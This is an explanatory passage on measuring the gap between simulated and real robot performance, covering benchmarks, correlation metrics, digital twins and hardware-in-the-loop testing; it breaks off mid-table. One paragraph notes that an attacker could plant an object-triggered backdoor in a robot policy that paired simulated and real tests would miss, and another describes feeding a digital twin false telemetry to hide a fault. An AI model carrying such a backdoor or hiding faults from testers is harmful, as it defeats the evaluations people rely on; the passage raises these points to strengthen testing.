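Engineers have two main ways to narrow the reality gap. The first is system identification, which fits a simulator's parameters to measurements. Engineers record how the real robot responds to commands, give the simulated robot the same commands, and adjust masses, friction and other values to minimize the difference between the two recordings. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) applies this method to a robot arm and hand, driving each joint back and forth with smooth, wave-like commands and fitting the simulated joints to the responses.

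The choice of movement matters because different parameters can have the same effect. The period of a freely swinging pendulum depends on its length but not on its mass, so free swings can't reveal the mass, and the engineer has to push the pendulum with a known torque. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) addresses this problem by designing movements that separate the parameters' effects.

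The second method, domain randomisation, draws each run's parameters from a declared range, so the policy has to cope with light and heavy cartons, or sticky and slippery ones. AdaDexTrack varied the mass, friction and bounciness of objects over a wider range than the properties of the robot, which had already been measured. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) notes that the real system may lie outside the chosen range, and that too broad a range can make a policy overcautious.

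*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compares fitting a simulator to measurements with randomising its parameters, using a pendulum as the test case. A second simulator with a hidden mass and length stood in for the real pendulum. Scores were negative, and values closer to zero were better. Without measurements, a policy trained on the wrong initial guess scored about −771. Fitting the simulator to five measured runs improved this to about −420 and ten to −344, after which further runs hardly helped. Randomising over a range wide enough to include the true values gave only −749. Once any measurements were available, training on the fitted values worked best.

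This supports measuring what one can, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the stand-in for reality followed the same equations as the training simulator and only two numbers were unknown. Rizvi and Tomar say that in practice the main errors usually come from effects missing from the model, such as friction, play in the gears, delay and contact, and that randomisation may be more useful in such cases.

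Neither method accounts for a physical effect that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the friction coefficient of the real gripper pads falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as they warm up during a shift, while the simulator keeps it constant. System identification might settle on 0.5, which is wrong for both cold and hot pads. Randomisation might draw 0.6 for one run and 0.4 for the next, but friction would not fall during any run. A policy trained on many friction values might still cope with warm pads, but the simulated tests provide no direct evidence of that. Real robots have similar problems. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists friction, contact and heat in the motors among the errors that remain after system identification.

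### Rare events and narrow scenarios

Simulation is the safest way to study events that are too rare to wait for and too dangerous to stage. A tester can start a run two seconds before a child steps out from behind a van, then repeat it with a wet road, a faster car or a child who steps out later. Chen and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to produce about 25,000 crash sequences as a reference for judging video models. They chose seven common types of intersection collision from national statistics and varied the vehicles' positions, speeds and directions.

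Converting the failure rate from such runs into a rate on the road requires knowing how often the simulated encounter happens in real driving. If a car fails in 2% of the simulated encounters, and such an encounter really happens once in a million kilometres, the expected rate is one failure in 50 million kilometres. The simulator provides evidence only for the first number, so the second needs evidence from another source.

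A large number of runs also doesn't guarantee variety. All of those 25,000 sequences belong to seven types of crash between vehicles at intersections, so they contain no information about a pedestrian on a country road. Singh and colleagues describe a driving campaign that varies the weather extensively but never combines a hidden pedestrian with delayed braking. A million such runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about three in a million for scenarios drawn in the same way, but would provide no evidence about the missing combination.

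More computing power doesn't fix this, because it only produces more scenarios of the same kind. Singh and colleagues recommend that testers declare which events a campaign can generate, report which ones it ran, and keep the failures. They also suggest keeping new scenarios hidden from the developers. A small campaign that does this can be more informative than a large one that reports only an average.

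### A simulated humanoid test

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes a November 2026 test that used separate scenes for practice and evaluation. The company gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running code to move the robot.

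The robot had ten tasks: play a melody on a toy piano, make a winning chess move, add a number on an abacus, carry a box to a shelf, load a dishwasher, load a washing machine, fit a part onto a cart, pour water through a coffee dripper, water plants and walk to a goal. Success had a measurable definition. In the coffee task, for example, at least 150 millilitres had to pass through the dripper, and the robot could spill no more than 5%.

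For each task, a model first had five practice episodes, each in a new scene, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details, such as another melody or shelf height, so a model that had only memorised positions from practice would probably fail. Each scored run began with a fresh copy of the notes and code from practice, so the model couldn't learn from one scored run to the next.

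GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, including partial credit, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 episodes, Fable 43 and Sol 41. Every model completed every walking episode, and Astra had perfect scores on the piano, abacus and cart tasks. But the models together left only five dishes in the rack across 90 episodes, and none finished an episode with any laundry in the machine.

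Astra's overall lead is large, but ten episodes per task are too few for precise success rates. A robot that succeeds three times out of four would still complete all ten about 6% of the time. The failures are also hard to interpret, because picking up a plate or a shirt depends on contact and, for the shirt, soft material, both of which simulators often represent poorly. The models may have lacked the skill, or the simulated hands and cloth may have made the task harder than it really is. Having a person operate the same simulated robot would help distinguish these explanations, because if the person could load the machine, the simulator would not be the main obstacle.

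### A simulator accepted for one purpose

A simulator can be good enough for one decision but not for others. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin controllers. People with this disease produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. In a closed-loop system, a sensor measures blood sugar, a controller chooses an insulin dose and a pump delivers it. The simulator replaces the patient, the sensor and the pump.

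*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes the 300 virtual patients in the simulator, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. The simulator's developers, at the universities of Virginia and Padova, drew each patient's parameters from distributions that describe people with diabetes. They also modelled errors in the sensor and the pump, so controllers have to work with imperfect measurements. Simulating a day takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, which stresses that good results do not guarantee good performance in patients. The simulator can test extreme situations and rule out bad designs before anyone tries them on a person. The FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials, not for trials in people.

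*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator ignored how insulin sensitivity changes during the day. The same meal therefore produced the same blood-sugar curve at breakfast and at dinner, whatever constant parameters were chosen. A 2017 version added daily variation, but older versions remained in use. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients* used a commercial version that assumes no daily change, and warned that this could limit what simulations with several meals show.

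The FDA later accepted the simulator for some tests of modified insulins and glucose sensors as well, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*. To compare the two long-acting insulins, the study's researchers first had to add a model of how the body absorbs one of them, which they built from patient data. Others have used the simulator for do-it-yourself insulin systems, as *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes, and for machine-learning controllers.

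*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* used 20 virtual patients in an open-source version of the simulator to test a controller that learns by trial and error. This test calls for more caution than the FDA's decision might suggest, because such a controller may come to rely on the simulator's simplifications, just as navigation policies use shortcuts that don't exist in the real world. A reimplementation also needs its own check that its results match the original's.

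### Digital twins

A digital twin tracks a single asset, whereas the virtual patients represent a population and don't correspond to particular people. A twin of the warehouse's seventh robot would receive that robot's joint positions, motor currents and gripper forces, and engineers would update the twin's parameters as the robot aged. Without this synchronisation, the twin would be an ordinary simulator that started with unusually accurate values.

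The incoming data, or telemetry, makes replay possible. If the robot drops a carton, an engineer can load the recorded state into the twin, rerun the drop and estimate forces that no sensor measured. The engineer can then run a what-if test by changing something, such as the arm's speed or the policy. Once the simulated robot acts differently from the real one, the recording no longer applies, and the twin has to predict the rest, with the same possible errors in contact and friction as any other simulator.

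A twin can also help detect drift, a gradual change in the asset or its surroundings. If the twin predicts that a carton will slip one millimetre in the gripper and the measured slip grows to four over several months, something has changed. The comparison alone doesn't identify the cause, which could be a worn pad, dustier cartons or a faulty sensor. Automatic updates can hide the problem. If the twin refits its friction coefficient every night, its predictions will keep matching the measurements while the pad wears out. Engineers therefore need to keep a history of the fitted values and set a limit at which someone inspects the gripper.

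Stale telemetry puts the twin in the wrong state. If a robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and its position arrives two seconds late, the twin places it three metres behind the real machine. In a what-if test of an emergency stop, the twin might then halt well short of a shelf that the real robot has already reached. Singh and colleagues warn that a twin can also still appear current after its data source, sampling rate or calibration has changed. They suggest monitoring for drift and recording where every measurement came from.

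False telemetry is worse, because an attacker can choose the error. If someone feeds the twin last month's normal force readings while the gripper is failing, the twin fits its parameters to a healthy gripper. A replay then hides the fault, and the next what-if test passes. The logs may be complete and unaltered but still describe a healthy gripper. Checking the source of the data helps, but it doesn't catch false readings from a genuine sensor that is damaged. A separate measurement, such as an overhead camera that shows cartons slipping, can expose both problems.

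The connection also needs protection in the other direction. If the same link can send commands to the robot, a what-if test could move the real arm. Testers should block that path and confirm that the block works before the first test, as they would with a sandbox's network boundary.

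## How well simulated results predict real ones

The most direct way to measure the reality gap is a paired test. Testers run the same policy on the same tasks from the same starting positions, once in simulation and once on the real machine, and compare the outcomes. For the warehouse robot, they might choose 50 shelf layouts, set up each one in both the simulator and the fenced aisle, and record whether the robot delivers the box.

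Developers often skip checking simulated results against real trials because real trials are slow. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AI agents that write programs for robots and found that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot.

### Matching the two halves

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five policies on 45 tasks, such as placing a spool between a whistle and a roll of tape, both in simulation and on a real SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. The simulation copied the arm and the table in front of it. To match the layouts, Hickok projected the outlines of the simulated objects into the real overhead camera's view and put the real objects in the same places. The policies' weights, the learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour, were the same in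 both settings, as were the time limits and success rules.

One remaining difference was that the real arm stood in surroundings the policies had never seen in training, while the simulation used its standard appearance. The comparison therefore measures the effect of new surroundings as well as errors in the simulated physics.

If the policies themselves differ, we learn even less about the simulator. In an earlier comparison, Hickok trained one policy on real demonstrations and another on about half as many simulated ones. Over 906 matched tasks, the first succeeded 61% of the time on the real arm and the second 45% in simulation. Nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from the simulator and how much from the training. *LocoManiLab* (2026), which tested three policies on a humanoid robot, has the same limitation because it trained each policy separately for simulation and for the real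 robot.

Settings outside the model's weights affect success rates too. Many policies plan a series of small movements and carry out several before using a new camera image. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) varied only this number in a simulator. One policy succeeded 0% of the time with five movements per image, 30% with ten and 94% with thirty. If the simulated and real runs had used different settings, the resulting difference in success rates would have looked like a huge reality gap.

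### Three kinds of agreement

A paired test can check three things: whether simulation gives the right success rate, whether it puts policies in the right order, and whether it predicts the outcome of a single attempt. A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose three policies get these results:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% |
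| B | 50% | 75% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

Researchers usually summarise such results with Pearson's r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. If x stands for a policy's real rate, y for its simulated rate, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all policies, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. In the example, r is high, at about 0.93, even though every simulated rate is 10 to 25 points too high and a developer who trusted the simulator would choose B when A is better. Adding 20 points to every simulated rate, or halving every rate, would not change r.

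Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, testers find the others that simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest gap in real performance. They then average these gaps over all policies. Simulation swaps A and B, whose real rates differ by 10 points, so each gets 0.10. C is ranked correctly and gets 0, so the average is 0.20 / 3, or about 0.067. Zero would mean no ranking mistakes. MMRV is small when simulation swaps only policies that perform almost equally well, since choosing the wrong one makes little difference to real performance.

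Two other measures use only the order of the policies. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of rates, and here it is 0.5. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. The headline figure for the same three policies can therefore be 0.93, 0.5 or 0.33, depending on the measure.

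Simulated and real outcomes of single attempts can agree by chance, so their agreement rate needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If a policy succeeds half the time in both simulation and reality, and the outcomes are unrelated, they still agree in half of all attempts. If it succeeds only 10% of the time in both, unrelated outcomes agree 82% of the time, mostly because both fail.

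The meaning of a correlation also depends on what its points represent. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports an r of 0.97 over 22 combinations of robot and task. Because some tasks are much harder than others, a simulator can reach a high r by reproducing those differences in difficulty, even if its results don't separate two similar policies on any one task. Choosing between policies requires the correlation across policies.

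### A correct ranking with inflated scores

All five policies in Hickok's test did better in simulation than on the real arm:

| Policy | Simulation | Real arm | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The first entry is a language model that writes code to control the arm and uses Galaxea 0.5, the second policy in the table, for grasping. Like Galaxea 0.5, the other three are learned policies that turn images and an instruction into movements.

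The simulation ranks the five policies in the same order as the real trials, so MMRV is zero. A random guess would get the order right once in 120 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Still, the 95% confidence interval for MMRV runs from 0 to 0.169, because each policy had only 45 attempts. The real order isn't certain either, because the top two policies differ by five successes out of 45, a gap that chance could easily produce.

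The simulation predicted the policies' ranking much more accurately than the margins between them. Galaxea 0.5 beat GR00T N1.7 by 11 points in simulation but by 29 on the real arm. A developer willing to give up 11 points for a faster or cheaper policy would have given up 29 in practice.

Some causes of the inflated scores are known. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. In the simulator, Hickok had also shrunk many of the larger objects to 70–90% of their real size.

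Single attempts had the same result in simulation and reality 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the policy. Across all 225 pairs of attempts, the real arm failed in 89 of the 99 where the simulated attempt failed, but succeeded in only 69 of the 126 where the simulated attempt succeeded. Simulated failure was therefore a fairly good predictor of the real result, while simulated success was a poor one.

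Hickok concludes that simulated success rates should be read as an upper bound on real ones. That fits this simulator and these policies, but other studies found that simulation underestimated real success rates.

### Errors in both directions

In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes automatically from a single video of a real scene and tested up to five policies on each of seven tasks. In a dish-stacking task, two policies succeeded in every real attempt but in only 34% and 64% of simulated ones. A third succeeded in 40% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones.

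MMRV on this task was nonetheless zero. Simulation ranked the weakest policy last, and the order of the other two did not affect the score because their real success rates were equal. But a developer relying only on the simulator would have seen a 30-point difference between two equally successful policies and rejected one that never failed on the real dishes.

Simulation underestimated real performance on most tasks, but when the robot had to clear a table, one policy scored 28% in simulation and 8% in reality. Averaged over the seven tasks, the correlation between simulated and real results (Pearson's r) was 0.911. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly simulation misranks policies, was 0.018, where lower is better.

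In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) also reconstructed a real workspace from video and tested three policies on two tasks. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real ones, except for one policy on one task, where the two rates were equal. The simulation ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with r at 0.98 and 0.99. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a random guess would put three policies in the right order one time in six, and with 15 trials per policy and task, a difference of 7 to 14 points is about one or two trials.

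*FabricBench* (2026) tested one policy on six tasks with fabric, which is hard to simulate. Simulation overestimated the policy's success rate on every task, but by very different amounts. The policy lifted a piece of silk in 98% of simulated attempts and 70% of real ones, while its rates for folding a T-shirt were 36% and 35%. The tasks ranked in the same order of difficulty in simulation as in reality, except for one neighbouring pair.

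| Study | What it compared | Simulated minus real success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hickok | Five policies, 45 layouts | +9 to +31 |
| *FabricBench* | One policy, six tasks | +1 to +28 |
| Sato and colleagues | Three policies, two tasks | −14 to 0 |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | Up to five policies, seven tasks | −66 to +20 |
| *Genie Sim Benchmark* | 22 combinations of robot and task | −11 to +8 |

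Simulated success rates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so subtracting a standard amount won't correct them. Even within one study, the right correction varies by policy and task.

In many of these results, policies tend to do better in the setting they trained in. The policies in the SO-101 test learned from simulated demonstrations and did better in simulation. Those in the DREAM test learned from real demonstrations and mostly did better in reality, as did the policies for SimFoundry's three hardest tasks, which had extra training on real demonstrations. Simulated camera images differ from real ones, so a policy trained on one kind may do worse with the other. This is only a tendency, and the studies differed in more than training.

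### Faults in the simulator

A software fault can also make simulated scores too low. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. In one run, a policy correctly placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one four-millisecond time step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

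The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX, the physics engine. When a container had thin walls, the engine sometimes calculated that it overlapped the object by about two centimetres, even though they were not touching. The engine then pushed them apart within one step. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of the policy's 44 failures involved such a sudden movement. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, which use exact object positions, failed in the same way.

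After Zhou and colleagues reduced the threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts on the five tasks, up from 89 before. Its results on 39 other tasks barely changed. The repair also made the simulated ranking of five policies match their order on a real robot, but the leading policies were so close that part of that improvement could be luck.

This fault would have been hard to find from success rates alone. The scripted demonstrations helped because, when a sequence of movements known to be correct fails, that suggests a problem with the simulator. Another check is to repeat a test in a second simulator. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 resting positions with no robot present. PhysX threw it out in 91% of them, and MuJoCo in 5%. This disagreement shows that at least one simulator is wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that both are right, since two simulators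 can share the same simplification.

### Paired tests for cars

The same two checks work for driving. A team can run one driving system through the same scenario in two simulators, or in a simulator and in a physical car on a closed track. Stopping distance, distance from the lane's centre and the time of the first braking command are more useful for the comparison than a pass or fail alone. For example, a car that has to brake for a dummy pedestrian might stop two metres short of it in one simulator and half a metre short in the other. Both runs pass, but the second leaves little room for error.

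The timing of the simulated and real tests also has to match closely. If the real dummy steps out a tenth of a second later than the simulated one, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour will be about 1.4 metres closer when the dummy appears.

Testers cannot stage the most dangerous driving scenarios on a real track, so tests that compare a simulation with the track use dummies, lower speeds and milder situations. Good agreement in these tests is evidence that the simulation models brakes and tyres accurately. It provides little evidence about how a frightened person or an impatient driver would react, because a dummy follows a script both in the simulation and on the track.

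### Agreement in new settings

The evidence for a simulator usually comes from the people who built it, using robots and tasks they chose. SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies that handle objects, is an example. Researchers had studied the link between simulated and real performance in robot navigation by 2020, and Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu and colleagues introduced SIMPLER in 2024. They matched the scenes' appearance and the simulated arm's control to real robots, showed that such a simulator could rank real policies, and proposed MMRV as a measure.

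*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) later tested SIMPLER and two other simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, with five newer policies and 1,115 real attempts. (A vision-language-action, or VLA, policy turns images and an instruction into movements.) The tests changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects. The average Spearman's ρ was only 0.40 for SIMPLER, compared with 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

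Results varied widely around these averages. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the instructions changed, but had no correlation with it when the scene's appearance changed. Unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most on the real robot and in REALM, whereas in VLA-Arena a new layout reduced it far more than new objects did. Developers who relied on VLA-Arena might therefore have worked on the wrong weakness. However, each combination of policy, task and change was tried only five times on the real robot, so the real rankings are uncertain too.

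Giving the policies a little extra training in REALM raised its average ρ from 0.70 to 0.875, probably by making the simulated images more familiar to them. Too much extra training lowered ρ because the policies started to memorise fixed movements. Unless the retrained weights also run on the real robot, the simulated and real tests no longer use the same policy.

Ide and colleagues found similarly moderate agreement. They ran five trained policies in SIMPLER's software and compared the results with success rates others had published for real robots. Kendall's τ was 0.60, meaning that eight of the ten possible pairs of policies were in the right order. MMRV was 0.064, so the mistakes mostly involved policies with fairly similar real success rates. Testing the policies with objects in less familiar positions gave the same τ and almost the same MMRV.

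The quality of the reconstruction also matters. Ranawaka and colleagues ran their policies in PolaRiS, another simulator that rebuilds real scenes, and the average r was more than 0.59 lower than in their own simulator, SimFoundry. In a task of putting a cup in a bowl, the policy with the worst real success rate had the best one in PolaRiS. The comparison favours SimFoundry, because PolaRiS works better when policies get a little extra training on its simulated images, and these policies did not. But it still shows that two simulators can produce very different results for the same policies.

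### Learned simulators as judges

A learned world model, which generates video instead of solving equations of motion, can also replace the simulator. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained one on recordings from DROID, a standard single-arm robot set-up shared by many laboratories. They compared its results with RoboArena, a public ranking based on real trials with the same kind of robot. Each run started from the opening camera images of a real trial and lasted 30 seconds, with the policy choosing its actions and the model generating what the cameras would show.

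Generating 4,186 such videos with eight policies took about 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The resulting scores matched the real ranking with an r of 0.989 and a Spearman's ρ of 0.970, which is about the ρ that would result if two neighbouring policies swapped places in the ranking. Agreement improved with more runs.

This is the strongest ranking result among these studies, but it is based on scores from 0 to 5, not success rates. GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images, scored each video. It looked for signs of a faulty video in the view from the robot's wrist and judged progress from the other two cameras. If an object vanished halfway through, the policy kept the points it had already earned. This is fairer than counting the run as a failure, but we don't know what the policy would have done next. The test also did not check whether individual generated attempts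 matched real ones, because the two sets of trials shared only their opening images.

Automated judges also make mistakes. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 systems that use such models to detect failed robot tasks. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These errors may cancel out in a ranking based on thousands of runs, provided the judge is equally lenient towards every policy. They matter much more when the judge is used to decide whether a single attempt was safe.

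In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team described a similar evaluator built on the video model Veo. According to Hickok, such evaluators have a general weakness because released world models often predict success for attempts that failed in reality. A model trained mostly on successful demonstrations has few examples of dropped cups to learn from, so it may generate a firm grasp where a real cup would slip. If this happens equally to all policies, every score is too high but the ranking does not change.

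### Correcting simulated rates with real trials

Testers who need an actual success rate can estimate it by combining many simulated runs with a few real ones. SureSim, which Badithela, Snyder and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a small set of paired real and simulated trials to correct the error in a much larger set of simulated runs.

Suppose the warehouse robot succeeds in 800 of 1,000 simulated layouts. The testers pick 50 of these layouts at random and set them up in the real aisle. The robot succeeds in 30 of them, compared with 39 in simulation, so the simulator overestimated the success rate on these layouts by 18 percentage points. Subtracting this from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 62%. The method works whether the simulator overestimates or underestimates success, because the paired trials measure the error directly.

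The 50 layouts must represent the full set. If the testers choose those easiest to build, the correction applies only to layouts of that kind.

Adding simulated runs to real trials reduces the uncertainty in the estimated success rate, and the reduction depends on how well simulation predicts individual real attempts. Let ρ now be the correlation between a policy's real and simulated outcomes on the same layouts. With n real trials alone, the variance of the estimate is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single outcome. With very many simulated runs, weighted in the best possible way, the variance falls to about σ²(1 − ρ²)/n.

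If ρ is 0.9, 50 real trials combined with the simulated runs give as precise an estimate as about 263 real trials alone. The equivalent number falls to about 67 at 0.5 and 55 at 0.3, and at zero the simulated runs add nothing. Simple subtraction, as in the example, can even increase the uncertainty. If real and simulated outcomes vary equally, this happens whenever ρ is below 0.5, because the noise in the simulated outcomes adds to the noise in the real ones.

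In Hickok's 225 pairs, simulated and real results have a correlation of about 0.46. At that level, adding simulation to 45 real trials would make them about as informative as 57 real trials alone, a modest gain. The gain for a single policy could be smaller, because part of the correlation comes from differences between the five policies.

A high correlation across policies does not guarantee a high correlation across layouts. A simulator could give every policy exactly the right success rate but assign the failures to layouts at random. Its ranking would be perfect and r would be 1, but it would be useless for this kind of correction because a simulated failure on one layout would provide no information about the real result there.

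### Dangers that a correct ranking can miss

Most of these comparisons count an attempt as a success if the object ends up in the right place, regardless of how the robot got it there. Two policies might both deliver a carton, one gripping it with a force of 20 newtons and the other with 60, but the stronger grip could crush a weaker carton or injure a hand. *Tacinf* (2026) therefore compares simulated and real grip force separately from success. For a robot that works beside people, the dangerous error is a simulated grip that is gentler than the real one, which success rates can't show.

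Pairing simulated and real tests can also hide a simplification that both share. While the language model at the top of Hickok's ranking reasoned, the simulator paused and the real arm held still. A typical real attempt took 197 seconds, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone, but the time limit did not count the pauses. The simulated and real rankings agree, but neither test shows whether the system could keep up with a moving conveyor.

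A few dozen real attempts are too few to measure rare events. If a policy completes 45 real attempts without hitting anything, its collision rate could still be as high as 6%, with 95% confidence. Simulated and real results that agree for the tested starting positions may also disagree for others. Ide and colleagues found two policies that both succeeded about 98% of the time in a standard simulated test. When the target object stood a few centimetres outside its usual range, one succeeded in 89.5% of attempts and the other in 22.1%.

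They also give a small mathematical example of why more measurements from the same positions cannot solve this. A number x grows by 10% at each step unless a controller pushes it back, and the run fails if x reaches 1 or −1. Two controllers act identically while x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and both bring it to zero. Outside that range, the first keeps correcting x and the second does nothing. Tests that start inside the range give the same results for both controllers, however often they are repeated and however accurate the simulator is. But if x can start anywhere between −0.95 and 0.95, the first controller always succeeds and the second succeeds only about 53% of the time.

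An attacker can create such a difference on purpose by giving a policy a hidden backdoor that a particular object triggers. If none of the paired layouts contains that object, the policy gets the same score in simulation as in reality, and may well rank first in both.

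## Software and hardware in the loop

A simulator that pauses while the policy computes cannot show whether the policy is fast enough for a moving conveyor. To find out, testers first run the robot's release code (software in the loop, or SiL). They then add real devices, usually starting with the robot's own computer (hardware in the loop, or HiL). The plant, here the arm and the boxes, stays at least partly simulated.

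### Deployed code and a simulated plant

A researcher's script might pass each simulated image straight to the policy and each action straight back to the simulator, but the released robot runs separate programs for the camera, the policy, the planner and the motors that exchange messages. A SiL test runs these same programs but connects them to a simulated arm. It can reveal that one program sends angles in degrees while another reads them as radians, or that a logging program blocks the planner whenever it writes to disk. Because this is production software, testers must also make sure it cannot log in to the live order system.

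Running the programs separately can change how well a learned controller performs. *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) describes controllers that learned by trial and error to position a hydraulic hammer. The researchers moved them from the training simulator to a second one, where the controller, the machine models and the simulator ran without a common clock. This caused delays that were absent in training, and the learned controllers did worse when the required accuracy was tight. A planning-based controller tended to swing around the target, so it was more likely to come close enough at some point despite the delays. As the tolerance was loosened, one learned controller nearly matched it and then overtook it.

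SiL tests usually run on a workstation, so their timing is poor evidence of timing on the robot's own computer. Singh and colleagues note that these tests cannot show when an embedded device will interrupt one task for another or slow down to avoid overheating. In *Patronus* (2026), a driving model with 10 billion parameters shared one consumer graphics card with the CARLA simulator. Each inference took 8 to 24 seconds, so the simulated car acted on reasoning about a scene several seconds old. A real car's computer might be faster or slower, but it wouldn't also have to run the simulator.

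Once someone has measured the delay on the real target device, testers can add it to the simulation. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) does this in CARLA by holding the car's last steering, throttle and brake command while a slow model would still be computing. With 50-millisecond frames and an inference time of 120 milliseconds, the car skips two decisions and keeps the same command for three frames.

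### One cycle of a hardware rig

Suppose the robot's real arm controller is on a bench, wired to a computer that simulates the arm in steps of one millisecond. In each step, the simulator calculates the arm's new position from its previous state and the latest motor command. The rig converts this position into the electrical pulses that a real joint sensor would produce. The controller reads the pulses through its normal connector and sends a motor command at the time set by its own program. The rig captures the command, and the simulator uses it in the next step. A controller that runs at 100 Hz updates its command once every ten steps.

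*Stability Analysis of Power Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulations for Grid Applications* (2021) gives two conditions for calling such a simulation "real time". The fixed time step must be short enough to represent fast changes accurately, and the simulator must finish all calculations, inputs and outputs within that step. An offline simulator can take extra time over a difficult collision, but a HiL rig cannot, because the real controller keeps running. If a detailed contact model takes longer to compute than the step allows, the engineer has to simplify it, lengthen the step or buy a faster simulator. The plant model in a HiL test may therefore be cruder than the one in the earlier simulation.

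When the simulator overruns its step, the simulated arm falls behind the controller's clock, so testers need to log overruns and discard the affected runs. An ordinary PC is risky for this work. *Petri Net Description of Biological Neural Circuits for Fast Hardware Prototyping* (2026) measured timing errors of up to about 905 microseconds on a Linux PC, almost a whole step in this example, compared with at most one microsecond on a simple microcontroller.

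### Which parts are real

HiL rigs differ in how much of the machine is on the bench:

| Type of rig | Real | Simulated | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor in the loop | The target chip, running the deployed code | Sensors, motors, wiring and plant | Computing time, memory use, rounding errors |
| Controller in the loop | The complete controller and its connectors | Everything beyond the connectors | Signal timing, response to a broken wire |
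| Sensor in the loop | A camera or other sensor as well | The scene in front of it | Exposure, noise, the sensor's own delay |
| Power hardware in the loop | Equipment under real voltage or load | The rest of the grid or machine | Real currents, heating, limits on motor output |
| Vehicle in the loop | A whole vehicle, often on a dynamometer | The road, the traffic and often the sensor data | Response of the engine, drivetrain and brakes |

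A dynamometer is a set of rollers or shaft brakes that loads a vehicle's drivetrain while the vehicle stays in place. It can imitate a hill by resisting the wheels, but the vehicle doesn't lean or slide as it would in a bend, so a simulator has to calculate those effects.

For cameras, testers can inject rendered images directly into the controller or show them to a real camera on a screen. Injection gives exact control over every pixel and time stamp, but it leaves out the lens, automatic exposure and the camera's own image processing. Using a screen includes those parts in the test, but the screen cannot match the brightness of low sun through a loading door, and a 60 Hz screen can show a change up to 17 milliseconds late. A screen is also useless for testing a lidar, because everything on it lies at the same distance.

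Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how much the choice of images can matter. They drove a small car around indoor tracks with two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other was modular, with separate software for finding obstacles in depth measurements, planning a path and following it. The researchers ran both in a full simulation, in a real car that received only rendered sensor data, and in a real car whose genuine sensor data included rendered obstacles. They then repeated the tests with everything real and counted the runs that ended in a crash or off the track:

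| System and course | Full simulation | Real car, rendered data | Real car, mixed data | Everything real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
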